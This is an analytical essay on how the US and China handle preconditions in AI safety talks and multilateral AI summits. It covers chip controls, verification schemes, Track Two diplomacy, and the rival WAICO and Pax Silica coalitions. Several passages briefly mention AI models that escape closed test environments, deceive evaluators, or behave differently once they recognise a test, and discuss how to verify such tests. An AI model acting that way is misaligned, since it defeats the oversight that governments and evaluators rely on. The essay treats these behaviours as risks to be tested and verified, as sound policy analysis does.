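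A state should concede when the chance that its rival is firm exceeds the total loss from conceding divided by the value of the talks. If the talks are worth 100 and the state could satisfy its rival by publishing a document at a loss of 10, it should publish whenever the chance of firmness is above 10%. If the state would lose more by conceding than the talks are worth, it should refuse even a rival that is certain to stay away otherwise. So an analyst who can't tell whether a rival is firm may do more good by finding a less damaging way to meet the condition than by refining the estimate.

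Refusing is also safer if a firm rival would still send a delegation but decline to discuss anything serious, a possibility that Yuyuan Tantian's wording in August left open. If such a meeting is worth 20, the threshold for conceding rises from 60% to 75%.

A state can sometimes hold out for a while and concede later. Suppose a delay lowers the state's payoff by 10 and reveals whether the rival is firm. If the state sees a 39% chance that the rival is firm, waiting is worth about 67, compared with 61 for refusing outright. At 79%, waiting is worth about 43, compared with 40 for conceding at once. With these numbers, waiting is the best choice between 25% and 83%. But a flexible rival that expects a concession at the end will sit out the delay and look firm, so the delay is informative only if staying away from the talks also hurts the rival.

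### Nine possible answers

| Answer | Main cost | When it suits | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the condition | The concession, plus any demands it invites | The rival is probably firm, and the step is cheap or reversible | A new condition appears before talks begin |
| Refuse | The talks, if the rival is firm | The rival is probably flexible, or the price exceeds the value of the talks | The rival stays away even when doing so hurts it |
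| Set a counter-condition | Delay, and a demand that is awkward to withdraw | The rival hasn't done what it is asking for | Both lists grow and nobody proposes a date |
| Trade | Whatever the state gives up | The two sides value the issues differently | One side delivers and the other asks for more time |
| Move it to another track | Some control over the agenda | Other officials have the power to settle it | The demand returns to the original talks |
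| Take parallel steps | The steps themselves, with no hold over the rival | Each side gains from acting alone | Neither side does anything it wasn't already doing |
| Leave the wording vague | A later dispute over what it meant | Leaders need a result and the details can wait | Both sides claim compliance while doing opposite things |
| Use Track Two | Time, for ideas that bind nobody | Officials can't meet or can't be seen to explore a compromise | The same ideas return each year and no official adopts them |
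| Wait | Whatever harm the talks would have prevented | The condition is likely to weaken | The terms get worse, or a crisis finds no channel open |

Washington apparently ignored Yuyuan Tantian's August condition, which amounted to refusing it. The New York talks went ahead three weeks later. In October Yuyuan Tantian published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the United States discuss in the November AI dialogue?"), which was more optimistic about cooperation than the account had been months earlier. The piece called for the two countries to agree on how to grade AI risks, to settle which incidents they must report and how quickly, and to give other countries more of a voice.

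They did not repeat the demand for American proof. If Washington had made a major concession in August to satisfy that demand, it would probably have done so for talks it was going to get anyway. But they also wanted consequences for a government that failed to report an incident, so their position had not simply softened. Neither government has publicly agreed to such consequences.

A counter-condition works best when it turns a demand into a rule for both sides. Washington could offer to let outsiders audit American developers if Beijing accepted the same audits for Chinese ones. If Beijing wants equal treatment, it would have little reason to object. If Washington instead demanded that Chinese companies first stop distilling American models, Beijing would probably add a demand about chips, and each government would have a new excuse to avoid talks.

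A state that decides to trade can limit its risk by delivering in instalments. If it splits a concession worth 60 into four parts of 15, and the rival takes the first part and does nothing in return, the state loses only 15. Instalments suit chip licences, which officials can issue in batches, better than disclosure, because a government can't take back a secret after the first instalment.

Moving a demand to another track can satisfy both sides, at least for a while. Because the AI dialogue sits within the trade consultations, Bessent and He Lifeng can leave chips out of the AI session and raise them in a trade session an hour later. Washington can say that it never bargained over safety, and Beijing can say that it never dropped the subject of chips. The arrangement will fail if He Lifeng starts to tie progress on AI to the outcome of the trade session.

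Vague wording allowed Trump and Xi to reach an understanding on military AI in November. According to The Straits Times, Bessent described it in a single sentence as covering "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". These are very different promises, since a computer that chooses a ship's route is involved in a military decision but not in a major action. Global Times reports that Xi spoke only of keeping AI under human control. Nobody had to settle the difference in Shenzhen, but commanders will have to. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

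Beijing answered the November chip rule with both refusal and waiting, threatening countermeasures but continuing to talk. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing should hold off on restoring its rare earth controls, which would wreck the trade truce, and negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team. But Beijing had limited time to wait. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, reported on 1 December that the two governments had postponed retaliatory trade measures only until 10 January 2027. Trump had also proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and threatened to double it if trade talks failed. If the AI dispute lasted into January, it could become part of a much larger trade dispute.

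### Whether to link chips to safety

American analysts disagree about what Washington should do with its chip controls while it talks to Beijing about safety. McGuire would tighten the controls and keep them out of the talks. To get an agreement, he would neither loosen the controls and hope that China keeps its word nor wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. That crisis came nine months before Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement and the partial test ban.

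McGuire thinks much tighter controls could stretch the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then fear American systems enough to want limits on them, and would keep its side of a deal because better American models could detect cheating. This is a plausible account of how China might come to want an agreement. McGuire gives less reason to think that Washington would still accept limits with a two-year lead, and Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt it.

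The gap has been narrowing recently. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmark scores by about 3% in October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Scores tend to bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so a 3% gap could still represent months of work. McGuire could also answer that the controls had loopholes, one of which the Commerce Department closed in November.

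Anthropic made a safety argument for tighter controls in a memo in May, saying that if Chinese models caught up, developers in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objected that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety talks could survive "sharper competitive denial", as Domino Theory reports. He warned that technical dialogue would become harder if Washington publicly attributed Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition.

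November nearly tested McGuire's approach, since Bessent's department wrote the new chip rule while he was leading the AI talks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. Xi still met Trump and raised AI safety himself, so pressure evidently did not stop the leaders from talking. But Triolo's warning was about technical exchange, so a friendly summit doesn't disprove it. Even before the rule came out, a China Daily editorial had called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. It would be stronger evidence for Triolo if Chinese engineers arrived at the next session without permission to share their test results.

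Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire also works, thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. He calls them "an act of aggression" and argues that, since they didn't stop China from building powerful AI, the United States shouldn't treat them as non-negotiable. A supporter could add that if the controls are losing their effect, Washington should trade them away while Beijing will still offer something in return.

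In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) says that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander agree. Mallaby may be right that the controls are negotiable in principle. But after Beijing refused most H200s, and with the defence bill pending, Trump had little to offer in December 2026 that Beijing wanted and Congress would allow.

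MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid a bargain. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank. In a parallel exchange, each side shares what it knows about a risk and then acts for its own reasons. Neither country would test its models only because the other had agreed to. Their example is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The two leaders negotiated when and where to announce it, but each already thought that humans should stay in control of the weapons.

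The weakness of this approach is that some safety measures are worth taking only if both sides take them. Suppose a country that tests a model before release loses 10 from delayed products but prevents harm worth 7 to itself and 7 to the other country. A country that tests alone has a net loss of 3, but if both test, each has a net gain of 4. Under a purely parallel approach, neither would test, and both would miss a deal that benefits them.

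Exchanging methods could change that result. If American and Chinese engineers taught each other enough to reduce the cost of testing from 10 to 6, each country would gain 1 by testing alone and no longer need a promise from the other. Sheehan suggests subjects where this might happen, such as building closed test environments that a model can't escape and testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test.

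Even supporters of modest talks disagree about how modest they should be. Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, military escalation and theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious for the next phase. Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with "selective sharing" about incidents, initially using information that is already public. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks governments lack the data for arms control on AI and would do better to discuss standards and guidelines.

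The parallel approach looks like the best of these proposals for the next few meetings. It doesn't require Washington to win a vote in Congress, or Beijing to accept the chip controls. But it would not limit development, and a government that wants limits will eventually have to bargain.

### When the condition is proof

A state can take parallel steps without checking what its rival does, but if its own step depends on the rival's, it will want proof that the rival has acted. Washington could easily have offered some of the proof about American companies that Yuyuan Tantian demanded.

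California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a 2026 federal executive order that set up a framework for AI companies to work with the government on risks. A short document listing these duties, the companies they bind and any penalties so far would answer part of the demand without revealing secrets.

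Beijing would have reasonable objections. Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, so he would be citing a kind of law his own administration opposes. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first on cooperation while the federal government went slowly. Such a move might build trust, but a state senator can't commit the federal government.

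The US government has also shown that it can restrain an American developer. On 12 June 2026 it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and the company withdrew the public one. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but kept the more capable Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. An American official might cite this as proof of strict regulation, though a Chinese official would notice that the restriction applied to foreigners.

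China's own rules would not fully meet the standard that Yuyuan Tantian set for the United States. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, distinguishes binding rules from official guidance.

| | California's SB 53 | China's binding rules on generative AI | China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Developers of the most advanced models | Companies offering AI services to the public in mainland China | Developers, as guidance only |
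| Before release | A published report on the model | Filing and a security assessment for some services | Advice on assessing risks |
| During training | A published plan for managing catastrophic risks | Duties on training data, which regulators may inspect along with algorithms | A request to check safety |
| Gives an independent evaluator continuing access | No | No | No |

The Framework, written by a Chinese standards committee, lists the dangers that worry American researchers most, including models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. But the Framework is guidance, so developers can ignore it. The binding rules apply to public services, and a company that releases a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) for anyone to download may not count as providing one.

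So each country could show the other some form of oversight. Chinese regulators have powers to inspect training data that California's regulators lack, while California requires developers to publish more about extreme risks than China does. Neither country could show that an outsider monitors its developers throughout training. If Beijing made such monitoring a precondition, Washington could fairly ask first for evidence that China does it too.

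China needs evidence from the other side more than the United States does. Almost all Chinese models are open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, so American agencies can download and test them without asking. Chinese agencies can't do this with the leading American models. Beijing's demand for evidence about American companies therefore has a practical basis, whatever its other motives. This imbalance could change if China keeps more of its best models closed.

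McGuire says that any agreement limiting China's AI development would be "impossible to verify". That depends on what the governments promise. A limit on training would be hard to check, since a country might hide a data centre or split the work among several. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons may be harder still, because engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. Testing before release would be easier to check, because it concerns a particular model at a particular time, and governments could verify much of it without seeing how the model works.

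Suppose the two governments agreed on 200 tasks that measure whether a model can escape a closed environment. Foreign observers could choose 50 of them on the day of the test, and the developer could run them on its own machines. The observers would see the results but not the weights, and the developer couldn't prepare for only those 50. The governments could choose the tasks using Singer's limits, under which neither side would share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or reveal how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data. Tests of escape would therefore be safer to share than tests of whether a model can design a pathogen.

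The observers would also need to know that the model the company released was the one they had tested. At the test, the company could give the other government a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. An inspector whom both sides trusted could then compute the hash of the released version and check that it matched. But companies update their models after release, so each important update would need a new hash and perhaps a new test.

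Other proposals differ in how much they expose:

- **Evaluators inside the laboratory.** In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving an independent evaluator the same access as an employee during training. No government would want a rival's evaluator to have that access. An evaluator from the developer's own country, or from a third country, could report only whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold, but the rival would have to trust that report.
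- **Location checks on chips.** Tracking of the kind in the Chip Security Act would reveal little about a company's models, but also nothing about whether it tests them. It might help to enforce a limit on large training runs.
- **Several partial checks at once.** Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches. They include security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build or properly test much of this technology.

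Combining weak checks can help considerably. If three independent checks each have a 40% chance of catching a violation, there is a 78% chance that at least one will catch it. This holds only if the checks are independent, and a government that controls the building, the staff and the power supply might defeat all three in the same way.

A government can avoid talks by demanding a complete verification system before it will discuss any promise. Washington and Beijing could respond to such a demand by trying one verification method on an old model that neither considers secret. If the method failed, they would lose little. If a government refused even that trial, its demand for verification would seem less sincere.

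### Waiting and going round: 2022 and 2024

China suspended talks with the United States twice over Taiwan, and both times Washington was unwilling to give Beijing what it wanted. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island, China cancelled talks between military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. Washington could not undo the visit and could only have promised to prevent another, but a president can't order members of Congress not to go.

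Waiting meant going without talks between the American and Chinese defence ministers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the ministers, and Beijing declined. In June, Beijing also refused to let its defence minister, Li Shangfu, hold a meeting with his American counterpart in Singapore while the United States kept sanctions on Li. Washington did not lift the sanctions, and the condition lapsed in October when Beijing dismissed Li for unrelated reasons.

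While its military talks with China were suspended, Washington looked for ways to restart them. Sarah Beran, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Biden, told KPBS that participants in Track Two meetings floated ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials then took those ideas into formal negotiations. In November 2023, 15 months after China had cancelled the talks, Biden and Xi agreed to restore them.

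The unofficial meetings let officials work out the practical details while they could not easily meet in public, so the leaders had something to approve, but they did not settle the dispute over Taiwan. It is hard to tell how much time this saved. Beijing may have wanted a successful summit anyway, and Beran, who is about to lead an organisation that runs Track Two talks, has some reason to think well of them.

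On 17 July 2024 China suspended its talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023. China's foreign ministry said China was still willing to communicate if the United States respected its core interests and created the necessary conditions, but American arms sales to Taiwan continued.

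Four months later, Biden and Xi made their Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons, although Beijing's condition for nuclear talks remained unmet. They made it at a leaders' meeting and presented it as an AI issue. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, says years of quiet Track Two discussion made the statement possible.

Working around the condition was faster than waiting had been in 2022, but it achieved much less. The suspended talks covered the countries' nuclear arsenals and ways to reduce the risk of war, and the Lima statement did not replace them. A state can probably work around a condition when the issue is narrow and both sides already agree on it. If it needs the rival to accept limits or open its facilities, it will eventually need the officials and the forum that the rival has withdrawn.

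Unofficial experts can't commit their governments either. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which runs some of these meetings, told KPBS that the meetings can gain time and lay groundwork but can't make up for a lack of leadership. Some participants also find the Trump administration less engaged with them than its predecessors were. An idea for restoring suspended AI talks might therefore reach Beijing through Track Two but make no progress in Washington.

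A better precaution would be to agree, before any dispute starts, to keep the most urgent channel open. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that when the two governments agreed on the AI incident channel, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Neither is known to have promised to keep the AI channel open if it suspends other talks. Each would give up little by making that promise while relations are good. Without it, a dispute over Taiwan could close the channel just when one government needed it to explain an accident.

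## Conditions at summits of many states

When two governments negotiate, each knows whose condition is blocking agreement. At a summit of 60 or more, a condition usually appears as a proposed change to a shared draft, such as deleting a phrase or inserting "voluntary" before "commitments". The delegation proposing it doesn't need to add that it may refuse to sign otherwise. Comparing successive drafts would show which states wanted which changes, but hosts seldom publish them, so outside analysts usually have only the final text and a list of signatories.

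### One text and many possible refusals

Under consensus, a text passes unless a state formally objects. A state that dislikes one paragraph can let the text through and put its reservation on record. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 14%, compared with 75% for a group of 29 states and 98% for two. Real states move in blocs and put pressure on holdouts, which improves the odds, but large meetings still tend to produce vague texts or none.

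The AI summits in Paris and New Delhi and the meetings on military AI asked governments to endorse a text individually, so no state could block it, and those that disagreed left their names off. But a host wants major powers to endorse its declaration, so a major power can still win changes by threatening not to.

How much a host should give up for a signature depends on what the host is counting, such as states or computing power. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report a UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Suppose 60 states are considering a text whose strength is rated from 0 to 100. The United States will sign only if the rating is 10 or lower, China if it is 30 or lower, and the other 58 states if it is 60 or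 lower.

| Strength of the text | Who signs | Strength × number of signatories | Strength × share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | The other 58 | 3,480 | 6 |
| 30 | The other 58 and China | 1,770 | 7.5 |
| 10 | All 60 | 600 | 10 |

A host that wants as many signatories as possible should keep the strong text and accept that neither power will sign. If the host cares more about including the countries where the computers are, it should weaken the text until the United States signs. The weaker text is worth having only if it asks the United States to do something it wasn't already doing, because otherwise the American signature adds only prestige.

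The four texts compared here differed in subject and in strength, and none was legally binding.

| Meeting | What the text offered | United States | China | Britain | Reasons the refusers gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit (REAIM), Seoul, September 2024 | Guidance on military AI, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes | China named no clause |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Principles for open, inclusive and sustainable AI, with cooperation on governance | No | Yes | No | Britain found it unclear on governance and weak on security; the United States gave no formal reason |
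| Military AI summit (REAIM), A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles on responsibility, chains of command and testing | No | No | Yes | No detailed public reason known from either |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | None of the three refused |

### Two refusals in Paris

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the final statement, while Climate Action counted 61 countries and the same two bodies. Governments can add their names after a summit, which may explain the difference. Both report that the United States and Britain did not sign. China did, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025).

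The text was largely settled before the leaders arrived. On 7 February, three days before the summit opened, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gave EU delegations the version "to be adopted" and described the only update as a minor change to the title. The British and American governments had most likely seen this wording, or something close to it, before they refused to sign on 11 February, so they were probably not reacting to a late edit.

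Vice President JD Vance, who spoke at the summit, did not say which part of the statement the American government objected to. A popular explanation for its refusal is that the new Trump administration could not accept the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". This is a reasonable inference, since the administration had just ordered a withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and ended federal diversity programmes. In his speech, Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and said that American AI must stay free of ideological bias. Those remarks fit an objection to international governance at least as well as an objection to the vocabulary.

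The prime minister's office denied the common assumption that Britain had followed the United States, perhaps hoping for a trade deal. Its spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. Britain joined separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity the same day, so it was not objecting to the summit as a whole or to the word "sustainable".

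The statement opens with a note, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), that limits it to civil uses of AI, as at previous summits. Britain hosted the first summit, so this limit alone can't have been the problem. A civil text can still cover the use of AI in cyberattacks or in building biological weapons, and a paragraph on those might have met much of the British complaint. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change is consistent with Britain's stated reason, though it would also have pleased the US government.

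Britain's later behaviour is somewhat better evidence. In February 2026 it endorsed the military AI text in A Coruña that the United States refused. One later decision under different circumstances can't establish what British ministers were thinking in Paris, but it counts against the idea that they simply follow the United States. Britain's stated reason is probably true but may be incomplete.

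The British and American refusals look identical on the list of signatories. But if the British explanation is right, clearer language on governance would have made Britain more likely to sign and the United States less likely. A host that treated the two countries as a bloc would have looked for one edit to satisfy both, and might have found that only the paragraph on security allowed one.

### What changed in New Delhi

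A year later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Britain. They were among the 88 countries and international organisations that initially endorsed it. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and did not require any government to change its laws.

The American position had not softened. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who led the delegation, called for "firmly rejecting" global governance of AI and said that "bureaucracies and centralized control" would spoil AI's benefits. The United States was evidently willing to sign a summit declaration as long as it could tell people at home that the declaration did not impose any governance.

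This suggests the American objection in Paris was more likely about governance than vocabulary. The Indian text also promised wider access to AI for poorer countries, which is close to what "inclusive" meant in the French one. The comparison is imperfect, because by 2026 the administration also had more to sell, which gave it a reason to sign the host's declaration. Kratsios used the summit to promote American AI exports, a new fund at the World Bank and Peace Corps volunteers to help countries adopt the technology.

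Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, during the summit. There is no evidence that India traded its accession for the American signature on the summit declaration. But Washington probably valued India's accession more than the declaration, and a negotiator who studied only the declaration would have missed it.

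### China and the military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the meetings on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. China endorsed the first text, a short call to action issued in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not.

The Blueprint called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That clause can't have been a red line for Beijing, because Xi affirmed the same principle with Biden in Lima two months later. He may have found it easier to accept from another president than from a group of mostly American allies, or he may have wanted something to announce at the summit. Some readers took China's absence from the Blueprint as a rejection of the nuclear clause, and a common reading is that China wants no limits on its military use of AI.

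In China's own explanation, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had sent a delegation and set out its principles on AI governance, and would stay open and constructive, but she did not name a clause that China opposed.

Beijing may instead have objected to the forum, since it wants the United Nations to lead. In December 2024 it voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM. The vote is good evidence that China accepted the subject, but it doesn't prove that the forum was the obstacle, because China signed texts at meetings outside the UN in The Hague, Paris and New Delhi. Those texts were vaguer than the Blueprint. China seems ready to sign general principles almost anywhere, but more detailed ones only where it has more influence over the wording. This is a guess from a handful of cases,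 and a published Chinese edit to the Seoul draft could show that it is wrong.

At A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the text, according to Reuters. The United States, which had endorsed both earlier texts, joined China in refusing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to be more limited than their adversaries.

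Analysts should judge both refusals by the same standard. Attributing the American refusal to a dislike of international governance and the Chinese one to a wish for unrestricted weapons assumes principle in one case and self-interest in the other, on equally thin evidence. Either government might have acted from either motive. A useful next step is to offer each the same content in another forum, such as a UN resolution for China or a bilateral statement for the United States. If a government accepts it there, it probably objected to the original forum.

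### The United Nations as "main channel"

On 28 September 2026 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether its new AI dialogue with Washington meant that China had changed its mind about global governance. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

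Calling the UN the "main" channel leaves room for others, and China uses several. Its insistence on the UN is therefore a position about where rules should come from, and only occasionally a condition for taking part. China probably favors the UN out of self-interest, because it has many supporters among the members and Washington can't keep it out, as it can from a club of allies. The UN's legitimacy is also a good reason to prefer it, and China can act on both reasons.

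The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and invited all 193 member states. The United States objects to global governance but sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Attending at working level let the United States follow the discussion and put its view on record without suggesting that the UN had authority over American companies.

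More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the meeting, and they are more informative than the speeches. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that poorer countries will be more interested in rules about dangerous models once someone helps them get useful ones, a condition few governments would state outright. A host that wants their signatures on a safety text should probably include that help in it.

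At a private meeting later in July, some participants thought the dialogue gave developing countries their first real chance to shape global AI governance, while others found it abstract. The dialogue also has a weak mandate. The UN's scientific panel on AI will run for three years, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought that doing so would politicise its evidence. So states can't yet use either body to bargain over a specific limit.

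### The organisation in Shanghai

Ten days after the Geneva session opened, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, which helped Beijing present WAICO as supporting the UN rather than competing with it.

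Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan were among the founders, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. Fudan University (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania all signed later, on 31 July. By mid-August there were 38 signatories, according to a South China Morning Post count cited in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

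The agreement's published aims are broad. The ministry's summary mentions safe and fair development but no test, limit or reporting duty. Joining is therefore very little evidence of a country's views on AI safety. It may be better evidence of what the country hopes to receive, since China has given official grants and loans for projects that use AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to the research group AidData.

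Beijing has not publicly told WAICO's members to avoid American initiatives. In June Mao Ning said that China wanted a "non-discriminatory" environment for AI, as quoted in Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026), and a July position paper defended every country's right to choose its own technological path. This openness suits China, which, as Kyle Chan of Brookings points out, needs to court other countries, while the United States already has a network of allies. Beijing might be less tolerant of members joining American initiatives if it had more to offer than the United States. In August it was also considering limiting foreign access to some leading Chinese models, and it has used its hold on critical minerals against the United States in the tariff dispute.

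### A condition that came after the signature

The United States has built its own coalition, Pax Silica. It had 24 signatories after its second meeting, in Washington on 25 and 26 June, and 25 once Italy joined in July. MacCarthy and Schonander mention an idea for another US-led coalition, to shape AI rules, which was floated at the G7 summit of leading democracies in June. Little else about the idea is public, and Tanner and colleagues don't mention it among the summit's results.

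At the June meeting, the United States and 34 others also signed a statement on AI opportunity. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the full text in *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories "express [their] desire" to promote innovation, "plan to" cooperate on supply chains and "seek to" attract private investment. The statement does not stop them from joining another body.

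On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter adding such a limit (*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, carried by the Indian Express). The draft says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and that signatories cannot combine Pax Silica with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It doesn't name China. Reuters had seen the undated draft and spoken to an unnamed official, but could not find out when Washington would send the letter or whether the wording would change. The report says the letter is addressed to the 35 signatories. If that figure includes the United States, as Tanner and colleagues' count implies, the letter would go to 34.

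The State Department would not discuss the leak, so for two months the only evidence of the condition was a draft. The department then put a version of the condition on record. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) quotes the department's warning that no member of Pax Silica can keep its trust while also "substantively engaging" with groups that promote a rival approach to AI. The warning confirms the policy but not that anyone sent the letter.

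The draft's objection is to membership of WAICO, which is easy to check, while the public statement's is to substantive engagement with it. The public wording could exempt a country that joined but never took part, or cover one that worked closely with WAICO but never joined. "Substantive" was also the vaguest word in Yuyuan Tantian's demand of 30 August, and its vagueness is useful to both sides. It lets Washington decide case by case whom to exclude, without anyone being able to prove that it has backed down.

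Lin Jian, another Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, answered a question about the letters by rejecting attempts to divide countries into camps, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported. A smaller state might ask Washington the more awkward question of why its partners should keep their distance if the United States can hold its own AI dialogue with Beijing. American officials could fairly answer that talking to a rival is different from joining its organisation, but they would then have to say which activities count as talking.

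### How smaller states answer

Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO by late October. It signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later, before the public knew of any American condition, so it could say that it had kept every promise it made.

Kazakhstan also had reasons to join both the American and Chinese initiatives. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) mentions processing its own minerals instead of exporting them raw, and attracting investment in data centres. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the country wants a say in the rules. But Kazakhstan depends more on American technology than on Chinese. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia's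 H200 chips, and the wait for an American export licence delayed the first. It is also building a data centre complex, with a planned investment of $10 billion, that is meant to run 100,000 advanced processors, including Nvidia's newest.

Whether such a country should give way depends on what it would lose by being excluded. Suppose membership of WAICO is worth 15 points to Kazakhstan, beyond the business it would do with China anyway. If Washington only removed it from Pax Silica's investment projects, at a loss of 20, Kazakhstan should stay in both unless it thought the chance of exclusion was above 75%. If Washington also held up chip licences, and the total loss came to 150, the threshold would fall to 10%. The draft letter threatens exclusion from the coalition, but Reuters' report of it does not mention licences, so a careful government would first want to know whether they were at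 risk.

Exclusion would also hurt the United States, which wanted Kazakhstan for its critical minerals and had praised it as the first member from Central Asia. But if Washington tolerates one double membership, others may follow. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and says it is considering joining WAICO. Washington would still have 24 signatories if it expelled Kazakhstan, but expelling ten countries would wreck the coalition. Smaller states are therefore safer if several join both groups at about the same time, and the first to join both takes the biggest risk.

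By October smaller states had found several ways to answer:

- **Say nothing and carry on.** Kazakh officials made no public comment on the draft letter. Four days after Reuters reported it, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Silence gives Washington no public defiance to punish.
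- **Reject the choice openly.** Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, said that American companies had the best chips and models, China had much cheaper ones, and his country wanted access to both. Uzbekistan had signed with WAICO and was not in Pax Silica, so it had no membership to lose.
- **Ask to join both.** Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said that Indonesia "should be able to be part of both". It is a founding member of WAICO and has nickel and copper to offer Washington.
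- **Divide by use.** Japan sides with the United States on chips and standards. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects it to use cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk work all the same.
- **Stay half in.** More than 12 countries took part in Pax Silica's June meeting as affiliates, and Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. A country under pressure could ask either group for a similar status.

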